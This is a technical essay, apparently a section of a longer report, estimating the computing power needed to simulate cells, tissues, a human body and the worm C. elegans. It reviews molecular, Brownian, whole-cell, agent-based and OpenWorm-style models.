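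Chemical reactions depend on the behaviour of electrons, which requires quantum mechanics to model. Researchers often apply quantum calculations to the few dozen atoms where a reaction happens and use an ordinary force field for the rest. Other force fields, including some trained by machine learning on quantum results, allow bonds to change throughout the system. These typically need tens to thousands of times as much computation per atom as an ordinary force field, and often also a shorter time step. Simulating a cell with working chemistry could therefore take 10^40 FLOP per day or more.

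The forces are also approximate where no bonds change. In one of the simulations of human cytoplasm that Mathur and colleagues review, three enzymes that break down sugar briefly formed a cluster, but which enzymes touched each other depended on the force field. An atomic simulation should be able to answer questions like whether such clusters form. Coarse-grained models add uncertainty, because merging atoms into beads changes the energy barriers between states. Mathur and colleagues say it is unclear whether these models can reproduce measured rates, such as how fast molecules diffuse. Small errors in the forces may average out over a few nanoseconds, but nobody has tested whether they do over a day.

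A simulation also needs a starting position for every atom, and no instrument can record all of these positions in a living cell. Stevens and colleagues built their starting model from average measurements. They placed the ribosomes using microscope images, but used a program to pack the proteins in at random. They left out loose strands of RNA and nearly half of the small molecules. For 66 of the 452 kinds of protein, nobody knew where in the cell they belonged, and 91 genes had no known function.

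In a small system, a poor starting arrangement matters less because the molecules soon mix and settle into a typical state. Stevens and colleagues do not expect the molecules in a whole cell to do this within 100 microseconds, so their results will depend on the starting arrangement. They plan to simulate several starting arrangements to see which results are the same in all of them. That could show how a typical minimal cell behaves, but an emulation has to start from the state of one particular cell.

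## The cost of simulating a cell molecule by molecule

Most of the computation in an atomic simulation goes into water molecules and vibrations that last femtoseconds. A program can skip both by treating each protein as one particle, or by storing only how many copies of each molecule the cell contains. This reduces the computing power needed to simulate a human cell in real time from White's 2.5 × 10^33 FLOP/s to a few times 10^20 FLOP/s or less. It also lets modellers include the chemical reactions that ordinary molecular dynamics leaves out, and they have simulated complete cell cycles of very small bacteria this way.

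### Proteins as particles

Brownian dynamics treats whole molecules as particles jostled at random and leaves out the water around them. Most such programs treat a protein as a rigid body, as Mathur and colleagues note, so it cannot change shape. At each step the program moves every protein by a random amount in each direction, typically

> √(2 × D × Δt)

where Δt is the time step and D is the protein's diffusion coefficient, a measure of how fast it spreads. This one number replaces all the protein's collisions with water. The program then adds any pushes and pulls from nearby proteins. When two proteins that react with each other meet, it can replace them with their product.

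A typical protein in a bacterium has a diffusion coefficient D of about 10 square micrometres per second, so it moves about a nanometre in 20 nanoseconds. This distance is a fraction of the protein's width, so time steps of roughly 20 nanoseconds are short enough to capture most collisions. These steps are ten million times as long as the 2-femtosecond steps of molecular dynamics.

Build a Cell, a network of researchers who want to construct living cells from separate molecules, used this method for an estimate at a workshop around 2018. A group led by the bioengineer Drew Endy asked how much computing a whole bacterium would take with reasonably reliable physics. They started from benchmarks with Smoldyn, a Brownian dynamics program. For 2,000 proteins, which fill a cube of cytoplasm about 100 nanometres wide, one simulated second takes about 20,000 seconds on a rented machine with two processors,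 or 4 × 10^4 processor-seconds. They took *E. coli* to have about 2 million proteins, 1,000 times as many, and assumed that each processor performs 3 FLOP per tick of a 3.1-gigahertz clock:

> 4 × 10^4 × 1,000 = 4 × 10^7 processor-seconds per simulated second
>
> 4 × 10^7 × 3.1 × 10^9 × 3 = 3.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The arithmetic is correct, and scaling the estimate in proportion to the number of proteins is reasonable because a protein collides only with its neighbours. The least certain input is the 3 FLOP per tick, which describes what the processor could plausibly have done in that time rather than what the calculation required. The result could therefore be several times too high or too low. With steps of 20 nanoseconds, the estimate is about 3,700 FLOP per protein per step.

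A table in the same notes lists the computing time for one simulated second as 2 × 10^4 processor-months, but the text's figure of 4 × 10^7 processor-seconds is only about 15 processor-months. The text's figures give roughly 2 × 10^4 processor-months for 1,200 simulated seconds (20 minutes), the duration in the table's other row. Whoever filled in the table probably entered the 20-minute result as the one-second result and then multiplied by 1,200 again. The group also wrote that a quantum computer with about 50 qubits could simulate a cell in real time, but they gave no supporting calculation and listed quantum estimates as future work.

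LineShine, the fastest supercomputer, reaches about six times the required speed on the test used to rank supercomputers. At its speed on sparse equations, which is probably a better guide here, it would take 17 seconds to simulate one second. Having to run the steps one after another would slow it further. To run in real time, it would have to finish each step within 20 nanoseconds, but a message between two computers in the same machine takes about a microsecond. A program that exchanged messages at every step would therefore run at least 50 times slower than real time, however many processors it used.

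The estimate covers only proteins, which it treats as spheres. It leaves out DNA, fats, small molecules and the way a moving protein drags its neighbours through the water. Including that drag requires Stokesian dynamics, which the group estimates takes 1,000 times as much computation. The group also priced a more detailed simulation at about $7,000 per simulated nanosecond. At that price, simulating one 24-minute cell division would cost 10^16 dollars, around 90 times the world's annual economic output.

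Researchers are now trying to add the missing biology. *The matter/life nexus in biological cells* (2024) describes a Brownian dynamics model of the minimal bacterium JCVI-syn3A that includes electrical forces and chemical reactions. The model's builders want it to simulate minutes of the cell's life, but they say it is at an early stage.

### From a bacterium to a body

The workshop stopped at *E. coli*, but its figure extends easily to larger cells. Fields and Levin put the number of proteins in a human cell at 2 billion, 1,000 times as many as in the workshop's bacterium, so

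> 3.7 × 10^17 × 1,000 = 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s per human cell
>
> 3.7 × 10^20 × 3.6 × 10^13 cells = 1.3 × 10^34 FLOP/s for the body

As a check, an estimate from mass gives a total of 1.7 × 10^34 FLOP/s, if the body's 45 kilograms of cells are as densely packed with protein as the benchmark cube. The two results agree because, as in molecular dynamics, the total depends almost entirely on mass.

The result is about one ten-trillionth of the computing power needed to simulate the body atom by atom, but still at least a trillion times the combined 64-bit speed of all the world's AI chips. Most of the computing would be used to track proteins as they drift between reactions. By Sarpeshkar's method, a nucleated human cell performs about 1.4 × 10^8 ATP-driven operations per second, so the program would use more than 10^12 FLOP per operation.

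### Counting molecules instead of following them

Modellers can avoid that expense by assuming that the cell, or each compartment of it, is well mixed. The program then stores only the number of molecules of each kind. The standard method is the stochastic simulation algorithm, which Goldberg, Jefferson and colleagues (2020), in *Exact Parallelization of the Stochastic Simulation Algorithm for Scalable Simulation*, describe step by step. The program calculates how likely each reaction is from the current numbers of molecules and adds these rates to get a total, a. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the waiting time until the next reaction to

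> (1 ÷ a) × ln(1 ÷ u)

The simulation then picks one reaction at random, in proportion to the rates, updates the molecule counts and repeats. The computing time depends on how many reactions happen, not on how many molecules are present. A processor that handles a million reactions per second would need 140 seconds to simulate one second of a human cell's ATP-driven operations. The real figure would be higher, because many reactions use no ATP and many run rapidly back and forth.

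Extra processors do not help much, because each reaction changes the numbers that determine the next one. Goldberg and his co-authors propose splitting the network of reactions into parts and simulating them in parallel. If a reaction in one part changes the amount of a molecule that another part also uses, the simulation cancels the other part's planned reaction and draws a new one. They had not yet implemented the method and warn that its speed will depend on how often reactions are cancelled. ATP could be a serious problem, since reactions all over the cell use it.

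The first whole-cell model, published in 2012 by Jonathan Karr and colleagues at Stanford University, avoided simulating every reaction one at a time. It simulates *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with one of the smallest known genomes. *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, a review from 2023, describes how it works. The model divides the cell's activity into 28 modules, each with the mathematics that suits it, and links them through 16 shared variables. Each module runs separately for one second of simulated time. The program then combines their results, updates the shared variables and starts the next second. For metabolism, the model assumes that the reactions settle into a steady flow within each second, so it doesn't have to follow the fast ones individually.

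Karr's group reported about 10 hours of computing and half a gigabyte of data for one cell division, figures that *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) repeats. The 2023 review gives about a day. The bacterium takes roughly nine hours to divide, so the model ran at or near real time. If a run used one processor at the speed the workshop assumed, it needed around 10^10 FLOP/s. Following the same cell's proteins with Brownian dynamics would take hundreds of thousands of times as much computing power.

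Later models of this kind cover larger organisms. The *E. coli* model includes 1,214 genes, just over 40% of those whose function is well known, and has more than 10,000 equations. The yeast model includes all 6,447 genes. About 70% of the genes it predicted to be essential were in fact essential, compared with 28% for the simpler metabolic model it was based on.

### A minimal cell in space and time

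The most detailed simulation of a complete cell cycle so far keeps track of where molecules are. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated JCVI-syn3A from birth to division, including metabolism, the copying of its DNA, protein building and the growth of its membrane. Their program combines four methods, which Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell* sets out:

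| Part of the cell | Method |
|---|---|
| Protein building, RNA breakdown and the movement of proteins and RNA | Random reactions and hops on a three-dimensional grid |
| Copying DNA into RNA, and the carrier molecules that deliver amino acids | Random reactions without positions |
| Metabolism | Ordinary differential equations for concentrations |
| The chromosome | Brownian dynamics |

The grid divides the cell into cubes 10 nanometres wide, according to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*. Molecules can react only with others in the same cube, and they hop at random between neighbouring cubes. This preserves the time a molecule needs to find its partner without calculating every collision.

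The chromosome is a chain of about 54,000 beads, each representing 10 base pairs. Simulating its replication nearly doubled the running time until the team gave the chromosome its own GPU, the University of Illinois reports. Even so, the program follows the chromosome's motion only in short samples. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026), by team members Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, explains that the Brownian dynamics for each two seconds of the cell's life covers only microseconds. Following the chromosome continuously would take at least tens of thousands of times as much computation.

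### How well it matched the real cell

Across the 50 cells that Thornburg and colleagues simulated, the average time to divide was within two minutes of the measured 105 minutes. An earlier model of the same bacterium that did not track molecules' positions gave 97 minutes. The new simulations also matched measured ribosome counts, RNA lifetimes and protein distribution. The ratio of DNA near the point where copying starts to DNA near the point where it ends shows how far the cells in a population are through the cell cycle. This ratio was 1.28 in the simulations and about 1.2 in sequencing.

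Some of this agreement follows from the inputs. Copying the chromosome took about 46 minutes in the simulations. The program copies at up to 100 base pairs per second, a speed based on measurements in related bacteria, and works in both directions from the starting point. A chromosome of 543,000 base pairs therefore takes at least

> 543,000 ÷ (2 × 100) = 2,715 seconds, or 45 minutes

The result does show that the simulated metabolism supplied DNA letters fast enough, because copying slows when they run short. The team also used microscope images to constrain the cell's growth, and tested and adjusted the model against experiments throughout the project. A stricter test would be to predict how the cell behaves in conditions not used to build the model.

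The simulated cells could not separate their two chromosomes on their own. Nobody knew how this bacterium does it, so the program pulled the chromosomes apart with an invented force of about 12 piconewtons. The model also leaves out polysomes, groups of ribosomes that read the same RNA at once, so it makes too little of some large proteins.

Maytin and colleagues later found a possible replacement for the invented force. Proteins called SMC complexes attach to DNA and pull it into loops. The expected share of the chromosome in loops is roughly

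> number of complexes × speed × time attached ÷ length of the chromosome

In a model of the chromosome alone, the two copies usually separated without the extra force if this value was above 1. The original simulations had 50 complexes that moved at 500 base pairs per second but stayed attached for only 4 seconds, which gives a value of 0.18. Attachment times of 50 to 100 seconds are closer to what biologists have measured in other bacteria. The explanation is still uncertain because the chromosomes separated only when the complexes moved at 200 base pairs per second or more. They did not separate at 100, the speed at which this cell copies its DNA, and the two speeds are often similar in bacteria.

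In the new model, the simulated chromosome becomes more compact than the real one, so the program periodically triples the width of the DNA to spread it out again. Maytin and colleagues suggest that much longer Brownian dynamics runs might make this unnecessary, but they suspect that the model lacks some physics, such as electrical repulsion between DNA strands. Without enough computing time, they cannot tell which explanation is right.

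### How many GPUs would real time take?

Each simulated cell cycle took four to six days on two GPUs, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). Four days is 5,760 minutes and six days is 8,640, so

> 2 × 5,760 ÷ 105 = 110 GPUs
>
> 2 × 8,640 ÷ 105 = 165 GPUs

would be enough for real time if the work could be split perfectly. The project's total of 15,000 GPU-hours for 50 runs gives a similar figure. That is 300 GPU-hours for each cycle of 1.75 hours, or 171 GPUs. The GPUs were Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100, with a peak of about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Real time therefore corresponds to 2 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s of peak capacity. The program probably uses only part of that.

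Splitting the work across GPUs is difficult in practice. In *Spatially resolved reaction–diffusion modeling reveals effects of intracellular spatial heterogeneity*, Wu, Spindler and colleagues (2026) used the same grid method for a yeast cell, which has about 1,000 times the volume of JCVI-syn3A. They modelled only the system that switches on when yeast feeds on the sugar galactose, with 39 kinds of molecule and 75 reactions. One simulated hour took about 25 hours on one GPU. Four GPUs ran it at most 2.5 times as fast, because they have to exchange data whenever molecules move between regions handled by different GPUs. A hundred GPUs would be much less than a hundred times as fast as one, especially for a cell as small as JCVI-syn3A.

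Wu and colleagues limited the computing power needed by using cubes 28 nanometres wide. With 10-nanometre cubes, there would be 22 times as many, and molecules would hop out of them about eight times as often, because diffusion time grows with the square of the distance. Together, these changes would multiply the computation by about 170, so simulating one small part of yeast's chemistry in real time would take more than 4,000 GPUs.

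### From a minimal cell to a human cell

Human cells contain 100 times as many kinds of molecule and 10,000 to 100,000 times as many molecules as the bacterium that Karr's group modelled, according to *Toward scalable whole-cell modeling of human cells* (Goldberg, Chew and Karr, 2016). A comparison by mass with JCVI-syn3A, which is about as small as that bacterium, supports the range. Dividing the body's 45 kilograms of cell mass by its 36 trillion cells gives an average of 1.25 nanograms per cell, about 35,000 times the mass of JCVI-syn3A.

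If the cost grows with the number of molecules, simulating one human cell in real time would take between 1.1 and 17 million A100s, or 2 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. An H100 does about three times the work of an A100. All the world's AI chips, equivalent to about 50 million H100s, could then simulate between 10 and 140 human cells. This assumes that the chips could share the work without losing efficiency, which the yeast results make very unlikely.

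This range is probably too high. A program can simulate metabolism with the same equations whether a cell has a thousand sugar molecules or a billion, and it can treat other abundant molecules the same way. Human cells are also less active for their size. JCVI-syn3A has to duplicate about 63,000 proteins in 105 minutes, so per gram it adds amino acids to proteins roughly 200 times as fast as the human body does. A larger cell also may not need 10-nanometre cubes everywhere. With Wu and colleagues' spacing and their short list of molecules, a typical human cell would need only about 900 GPUs.

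A human cell is also more complicated than a large quantity of bacterial cytoplasm. It has a nucleus, mitochondria and other compartments that move and change shape. With 100 times as many kinds of molecule, there are 10,000 times as many pairs that might interact. Many human proteins also have several sites where enzymes attach or remove a chemical group, and a protein with ten such sites has 1,024 possible forms. According to the 2023 review, the computation needed by the usual method of solving for steady metabolic flows grows with the cube of the model's size, so a model 100 times as large needs a million times as much.

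Karr's approach is harder to scale up, because its cost depends mainly on the number of kinds of molecule. If the work grows in proportion, a human cell would take about 10^12 FLOP/s, and if it grows with the cube, 10^16. Nearly all of the body's total would come from its 7 trillion nucleated cells. The modellers themselves did not calculate any of these figures for human cells or bodies:

| Model | What the program stores | Bacterium, FLOP/s | Human cell, FLOP/s | Human body, FLOP/s |
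|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a Cell | Position of every protein | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^20 | 10^34 |
| Thornburg and colleagues | Positions on a grid, plus the chromosome and membrane | 2 to 3 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 | 10^33 to 10^34 |
| Karr's group | Mostly the number of each kind of molecule | 10^10 | 10^12 to 10^16 | 10^25 to 10^29 |

The *E. coli* in the first row has about 30 times as many proteins as JCVI-syn3A, which accounts for part of the difference between the first two rows. The gap to the third row is much larger, mostly because that simulation doesn't track the positions of molecules.

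### Missing measurements and tools

People who build these models worry at least as much about data as about computing. For *A blueprint for human whole-cell modeling*, Szigeti, Roth and colleagues surveyed 214 scientists who model biological systems, nearly all of them academics. Of these, 82% said a lack of experimental methods and data holds their work back. Far fewer named incompatible models (30%) or poor tools for testing models (31%), calibrating them (21%) or building them (15%). A shortage of computing power was not among the main complaints. However, most of the respondents model single pathways, which takes only ordinary computers, so the survey provides little evidence about whether simulating a complete human cell is computationally feasible.

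The most serious gap is in reaction rates. A model needs values for how fast each enzyme works and how tightly each molecule binds its partners, but most large-scale experiments measure only how much of each molecule is present. Published rates for the same enzyme vary widely, and sometimes the only measurement comes from a distantly related organism. Fewer than 30% of the parameters in Karr's model came from experiments. Researchers used that model to predict the rates of several important enzymes, then measured those rates. The measurements supported the predictions but differed from older published values by up to 10,000-fold.

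Measured rates can also contradict one another. The parameters in the *E. coli* model all come from experiments, but the measured speeds of ribosomes and RNA polymerases were too low to produce the cell's measured growth. Even for JCVI-syn3A, biologists do not know what every protein does or how fast it works (*Recent methods from statistical inference and machine learning to improve integrative modeling*, 2024). Some researchers hope machine learning can fill in missing rates, and others avoid the need for rates by training "virtual cell" models directly on experimental data.

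In *Emerging whole-cell modeling principles and methods* (Goldberg, Szigeti and colleagues, 2017), many of the same researchers say that to model human cells they would need instruments that can measure every protein and small molecule in single cells over time, and methods that can measure the rates of all the interactions between them. They also found no modelling language that covers every process in a cell, and no simulator that combines all the necessary mathematical methods with a way to handle proteins that have huge numbers of possible forms.

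Modellers also can't simply join up existing models. Szigeti and colleagues counted 177 published models of signalling and 121 of metabolism, but only one each of translation and DNA repair, and none of transcription. The models often use different names, units and assumptions. For instance, many signalling models treat gene activity as constant, while models of gene control predict how it changes. The *M. genitalium* model took more than ten person-years to build, for a cell with about 500 genes, and a human cell has 40 times as many.

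Their plan for a human model has three phases. A few laboratories would first develop the tools and model a handful of pathways. A larger consortium would then model every major pathway, and finally the whole field would combine these into a model of one complete cell. They chose a line of human embryonic stem cells called H1 because it is well studied, genetically stable and easy to grow. They expect researchers could later adapt the model to other cell types and to individual patients by adding measurements from the relevant cells. Simulating a whole body would require adapting the model to about 400 cell types, including neurons and muscle fibres, which are much harder to grow and measure than stem cells.

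## Simulations that treat each cell as a unit, from tissues to a whole worm

A simulation needs much less computing power if it leaves out the cell's interior and treats each cell as one simple unit. Simulating a human body this way in real time, with one update per simulated minute, would take about 10^16 FLOP/s. That is a billionth of the lowest estimate for a simulation that counts the molecules in all the body's cells. Researchers have already run simulations with half a trillion such units, but they have had much less success with *C. elegans*, a whole animal with only 959 somatic cells. The worm is therefore a good test of whether computing power is what limits this work.

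### How one update works

Programmers call these simulations agent-based. An agent is an object that follows its own rules and reacts to whatever is near it, and in a tissue model it is usually one cell. A typical update has four steps:

1. The program finds each cell's neighbours. It divides space into boxes as wide as the longest distance at which two cells can affect each other, so it only has to search a cell's own box and the adjacent ones.
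2. It calculates the forces between neighbours. Overlapping cells push each other apart, and cells that stick together resist separation.
3. It applies the rules. A cell may grow, divide, die, move or release a chemical, depending on its type and surroundings.
4. It updates the surroundings, such as the oxygen level at each point.

Each cell interacts only with its neighbours, so the work grows in proportion to the number of cells, and a tissue is easy to divide among many computers. Each computer simulates one region and keeps copies of the cells just across its borders. After every update, the computers refresh these copies and transfer any cells that have crossed a border.

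### The largest runs

BioDynaMo, a widely used program of this kind, runs on a single server, which limits it to about 1.72 billion agents. Breitwieser, Hesam and colleagues (2025), in *TeraAgent*, extended it to many servers. Their largest run, on the Dutch national supercomputer, had 501.51 billion agents, 84 times as many as the previous record, an epidemic model with 6 billion. They also compared their program with Biocellion, an older tissue simulator:

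| Run | Agents | Processor cores | Memory | Seconds per update | Bytes per agent | Core time per agent per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biocellion | 1.72 × 10^9 | 4,096 | not given | 4.46 | not given | 11 microseconds |
| TeraAgent, two servers | 1.72 × 10^9 | 144 | not given | 15.8 | not given | 1.3 microseconds |
| TeraAgent, 128 servers | 1.02 × 10^11 | 24,576 | 40 terabytes | 7.1 | 390 | 1.7 microseconds |
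| TeraAgent, 438 servers | 5.02 × 10^11 | 84,096 | 92 terabytes | 147 | 180 | 25 microseconds |

The last two columns follow from the others. For the run with 102.4 billion agents,

> 4 × 10^13 bytes ÷ 1.024 × 10^11 agents = 390 bytes per agent
>
> 24,576 cores × 7.1 seconds ÷ 1.024 × 10^11 agents = 1.7 × 10^-6 core-seconds per agent

The largest run used less than half as much memory per agent but nearly 15 times as much processor time. To fit the agents into memory, Breitwieser and colleagues switched off every optimisation that needed extra space and stored numbers at 32 bits. Each agent then took up 180 bytes, enough for about 45 numbers, including some the program needs for bookkeeping. Both large runs lasted only ten updates, which is enough to show that the program can handle a model of that size but too few to reveal much about a tissue.

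### From half a trillion cells to a body

The body's 36 trillion cells are 72 times as many as the agents in the largest run. Scaling up the memory and the faster of the two large runs gives

> 3.6 × 10^13 cells × 180 to 390 bytes = 6.5 × 10^15 to 1.4 × 10^16 bytes
>
> 3.6 × 10^13 cells × 1.7 × 10^-6 core-seconds = 6.1 × 10^7 core-seconds per update

The state of the body would fit in the memory of 23,000 to 49,000 AI chips with 288 gigabytes each, fewer than the largest data centres contain.

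The computing power needed depends on the time step. Cells in a growing tissue move and divide over hours, so one update per simulated minute is reasonable. Running in real time would then take about a million cores, 12 times as many as the largest run used. If each core performs 10^10 FLOP/s, roughly what Build a Cell assumed in its estimate for a bacterium, the total is 10^16 FLOP/s. That is about half of what LineShine, the fastest supercomputer, achieves on sparse equations.

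The true figure could be well over ten times higher, because the largest run was much slower per agent. Adding servers also reduces efficiency. When Breitwieser and colleagues went from one server to 128 with the same number of agents per server, each update took two to three times as long. Treating most of the 29 trillion red blood cells and platelets as a fluid, however, could lower the figure.

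Real time is also too slow for many questions in tissue modelling, because a tumour that takes five years to grow would take five years to simulate. Faster processes need much more computing power. Following a heartbeat through every cell of the body in millisecond steps would take 60,000 times as many updates and about 6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

### What these models can predict

Cell-based models are good at showing how the behaviour of single cells adds up to the behaviour of a tissue. In one of Breitwieser and colleagues' tests, a simulated ball of tumour cells grew at the same rate as real ones in the laboratory throughout the period compared. Such a model can also predict how much smaller the tumour would be if a drug halved the rate of cell division, but not whether the drug would halve it, because the modeller sets the division rate as one of the model's rules.

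*MorphoSim*, a simulation of the worm's embryo, has the same limitation. It follows the embryo from one cell to 102 and gives each cell a flexible shape. It takes the order, timing and direction of the divisions and the relative sizes of the daughter cells from measurements of real embryos, then calculates how the cells push and pull one another into place. The simulation therefore could not predict the effect of a mutation that changes when a cell divides unless someone first measured the new timing.

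Computing power limits some of this research. Breitwieser and colleagues cite a model of a tumour with blood vessels whose builders had to stop at 400 cubic millimetres, about one 175,000th of the volume of a human body. A single neuron may also require several hundred agents to represent its long branches, so the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would take trillions. TeraAgent cannot yet run BioDynaMo's neuron models, because in those models one agent can change the state of another.

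### OpenWorm

By the same arithmetic, the worm's 959 somatic cells would need less than 400 kilobytes of memory, and a single core could update them all in under two milliseconds. Finding the rules is harder. Millions of tumour cells can share one set, but the worm's 302 individually named neurons differ in their connections and roles. A model of the worm's behaviour also needs muscles, a flexible body and something for the body to push against.

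The OpenWorm project set out in 2011 to build such a model with volunteers and freely available software. According to an early article in Communications of the ACM, the team planned to model the neurons, the muscles and how they produce crawling first, then add sense organs and eventually the proteins and DNA inside the cells. Stephen Larson, the project's coordinator, said one aim was to find out how little biological realism a model needs to explain the worm's behaviour.

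In the model described by Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018) in *OpenWorm*, a program called c302 calculates the voltages of the neurons and then the electrical activity and calcium levels of the muscles. A second program, Sibernetic, converts the calcium levels into forces. It represents the body and the surrounding liquid as particles that press on one another, and moves them at each step. The researchers can then compare the outline of the simulated worm with videos of real worms.

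The connected programs made the body move, but signals travelled only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm could not sense its surroundings or posture, or react to touch. Sarma and colleagues called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". The main gap was in the ion channels, the pores that control a cell's voltage. Researchers had electrical recordings for only a small minority of the worm's channels and had to estimate the rest from similar channels in other animals.

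The simulated liquid takes more computing than the neurons. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, OpenWorm puts the body at about 100,000 particles and rates its computing demand as high, compared with moderate to high for the cells. The early developers used workstations with several GPUs and expected to need supercomputers later. Larson doubted at the time that a model with 100 times as many cells would be feasible.

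Progress since then has been slow. OpenWorm's current roadmap runs from phase 0 to phase 9, with 959 specialised cells expected at the end of phase 6. Only the core simulation of phase 0 is working, and it still has 83 open issues.

### Later worm models

BAAIWorm, released in 2024, added the missing feedback from the body to the neurons. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it models 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than 2 micrometres long. The body consists of 3,341 small tetrahedra and 96 muscles, and simplifying the liquid lets the simulation run in real time at 30 frames per second. The simulated worm zigzags towards food as real worms do. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that combine a brain with a body, also reports this behaviour.

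The model's builders checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the others by functional group. They adjusted the connection strengths, which they had not measured, until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. An independent group spent six weeks in 2025 trying to reproduce the results and describes the attempt in *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)*. They got the program running, but the simulated worm's distance from the food consistently diverged from what they expected. They discussed this with one of BAAIWorm's creators but do not report a fix, so it is unclear how robust the zigzag movement is.

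Simpler models can crawl too. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) models 279 neurons and reduces the body to a flexible rod in two dimensions, which keeps the computation small. The simulated worm's posture changes with the surrounding fluid much as a real worm's does. *The roles of feedback loops in the Caenorhabditis elegans rhythmic forward locomotion* shows that simplified neural wiring can produce forward crawling once an evolutionary algorithm has adjusted the properties of the neurons and muscles to match videos of real worms.

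The clearest figures for computing time cover the neurons alone. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, ran an OpenWorm network with 302 simple neurons and 3,119 connections, without muscles or a body. They used time steps of 0.02 milliseconds, or 50,000 steps per simulated second. At a rough 10 FLOP per neuron or connection per step, real time requires

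> (302 + 3,119) × 50,000 × 10 = 1.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s

or about 0.003% of an H100's peak for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On a small Nvidia computer limited to 15 watts, 0.3 seconds of the worm's life nevertheless took 31 seconds, about 100 times slower than real time. A network of only two neurons took 12 seconds on the same machine, so a large part of the time was fixed overhead. On Loihi 2, an Intel chip designed for networks of neurons, the full network took 0.026 seconds, nearly 12 times faster than real time.

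The speed is little evidence of how well the network imitates a worm. When Rosen and colleagues stimulated two touch-sensitive neurons in the tail, no other neuron fired. The voltage changed in 18 neurons on the Intel chip but only 13 on the Nvidia computer. They based the strength of each connection on the number of contacts seen under the microscope. Larson also points out that almost none of the worm's real neurons fire electrical spikes, although this model's neurons communicate only through spikes.

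Other researchers train artificial neural networks on recordings of the worm's neurons instead of modeling the biology. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a 2024 study in which networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The prediction error fell steadily as the researchers added data. By extrapolation, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

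Realistic movement is weak evidence that a model works like the animal. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the worm's wiring to a simulated fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the simulated fly walked like a real one. They call this result biologically meaningless, because the training can produce the right behaviour from the wrong nervous system. No model of the worm has met the stricter standard proposed in a 2025 essay in Asterisk, that a simulated worm should respond to a poke or a flash of light as a real one would, and that its errors should not build up over time.

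### Larson's worst-case default

Drawing on his years with OpenWorm, Larson told Open Philanthropy in 2019 and 2020 that no model captured even 50% of the behaviour of the worm's nervous system. He said that a very simple network can crawl forwards but cannot switch to crawling backwards without retraining. Even then, nobody knows whether it reverses as often as a real worm or for the same reasons.

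He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a simplification is safe. He plans to include as much detail as seems necessary, reproduce the worm's behaviour under many conditions, and only then find out what can be removed. Until someone has done that, he thinks an estimate of the computing power needed should assume the worst case and allow for all the information processing in cell biology.

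He gives several reasons. Gene activity can be seen as a slow form of computation, and a cell may store memories in its mix of proteins. Temperature and acidity affect neurons, and he tried and failed to show that models can ignore them. Small differences can also spread through a network and grow. He suspects that neuroscientists emphasise electrical spikes and synapses partly because these are easier to measure. The worm's synapses are not simple, since they have about half as many kinds of protein on the receiving side as a mammal's.

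The cost of this default depends on how one represents cell biology. An adult worm has a volume of 2 to 6 million cubic micrometres, so it weighs about 4 micrograms. Applying the methods used earlier for human cells gives these figures for simulating a worm in real time:

| What the program represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 302 simple neurons and their connections | 2 × 10^9 |
| The number of each kind of molecule in all 959 cells | 10^15 to 10^19 |
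| Molecules on a fine grid, scaled up by mass from the minimal bacterium | 2 to 3 × 10^23 |
| Every atom | 10^37 |

The second row assumes that a worm cell takes as much computing power to simulate as a human cell, because the two species have a similar number of genes. "All the information processing in cell biology" could refer to either the second or the third row. The simulation in the second row might fit on a few dozen GPUs or might need several LineShines. The one in the third row would need more than 20 times the 64-bit capacity of all the world's AI chips.

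The default makes sense as a rule for budgeting, since a laboratory that buys too small a computer may find its model useless. It is less convincing as a best guess. The simple models that failed used connection strengths nobody had measured, and a simple model with the right values might have worked, so their failure does not show that simple neurons are inadequate. OpenWorm does not follow the default in practice. Sarma and colleagues, including Larson, chose ion channels as the finest level of detail and argued that a combined model needs no more detail than the separate models biologists have already built.

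Larson also accepts part of the opposing argument. His interviewer, Joseph Carlsmith, pointed out that fairly small artificial networks can learn to control simulated bodies that run or wrestle. Larson thought it possible that the worm's 302 neurons do not perform very much computation that matters for behaviour. Overall, he thinks the evidence is too weak to support any particular FLOP/s figure. He also suggests that FLOP/s may be the wrong measure, because moving data between processors can be a tighter limit.

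### Was computing power the obstacle?

Most people who have tried to explain the slow progress blame missing data. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but they mapped it from electron microscope images of slices of dead worms. *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (jefftk, 2011) quotes David Dalrymple, who started a separate worm project at MIT, comparing the wiring to a circuit diagram with only the wires left. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth told jefftk that for many synapses, nobody even knew whether they excite or inhibit the next neuron.

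Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, tested the worm's wiring as a general-purpose computer by keeping the network fixed and training only a small output stage to perform various tasks. Randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better. A worm does not face these tasks, and the results varied with the setup, but they also give no sign that the wiring alone contains the worm's abilities.

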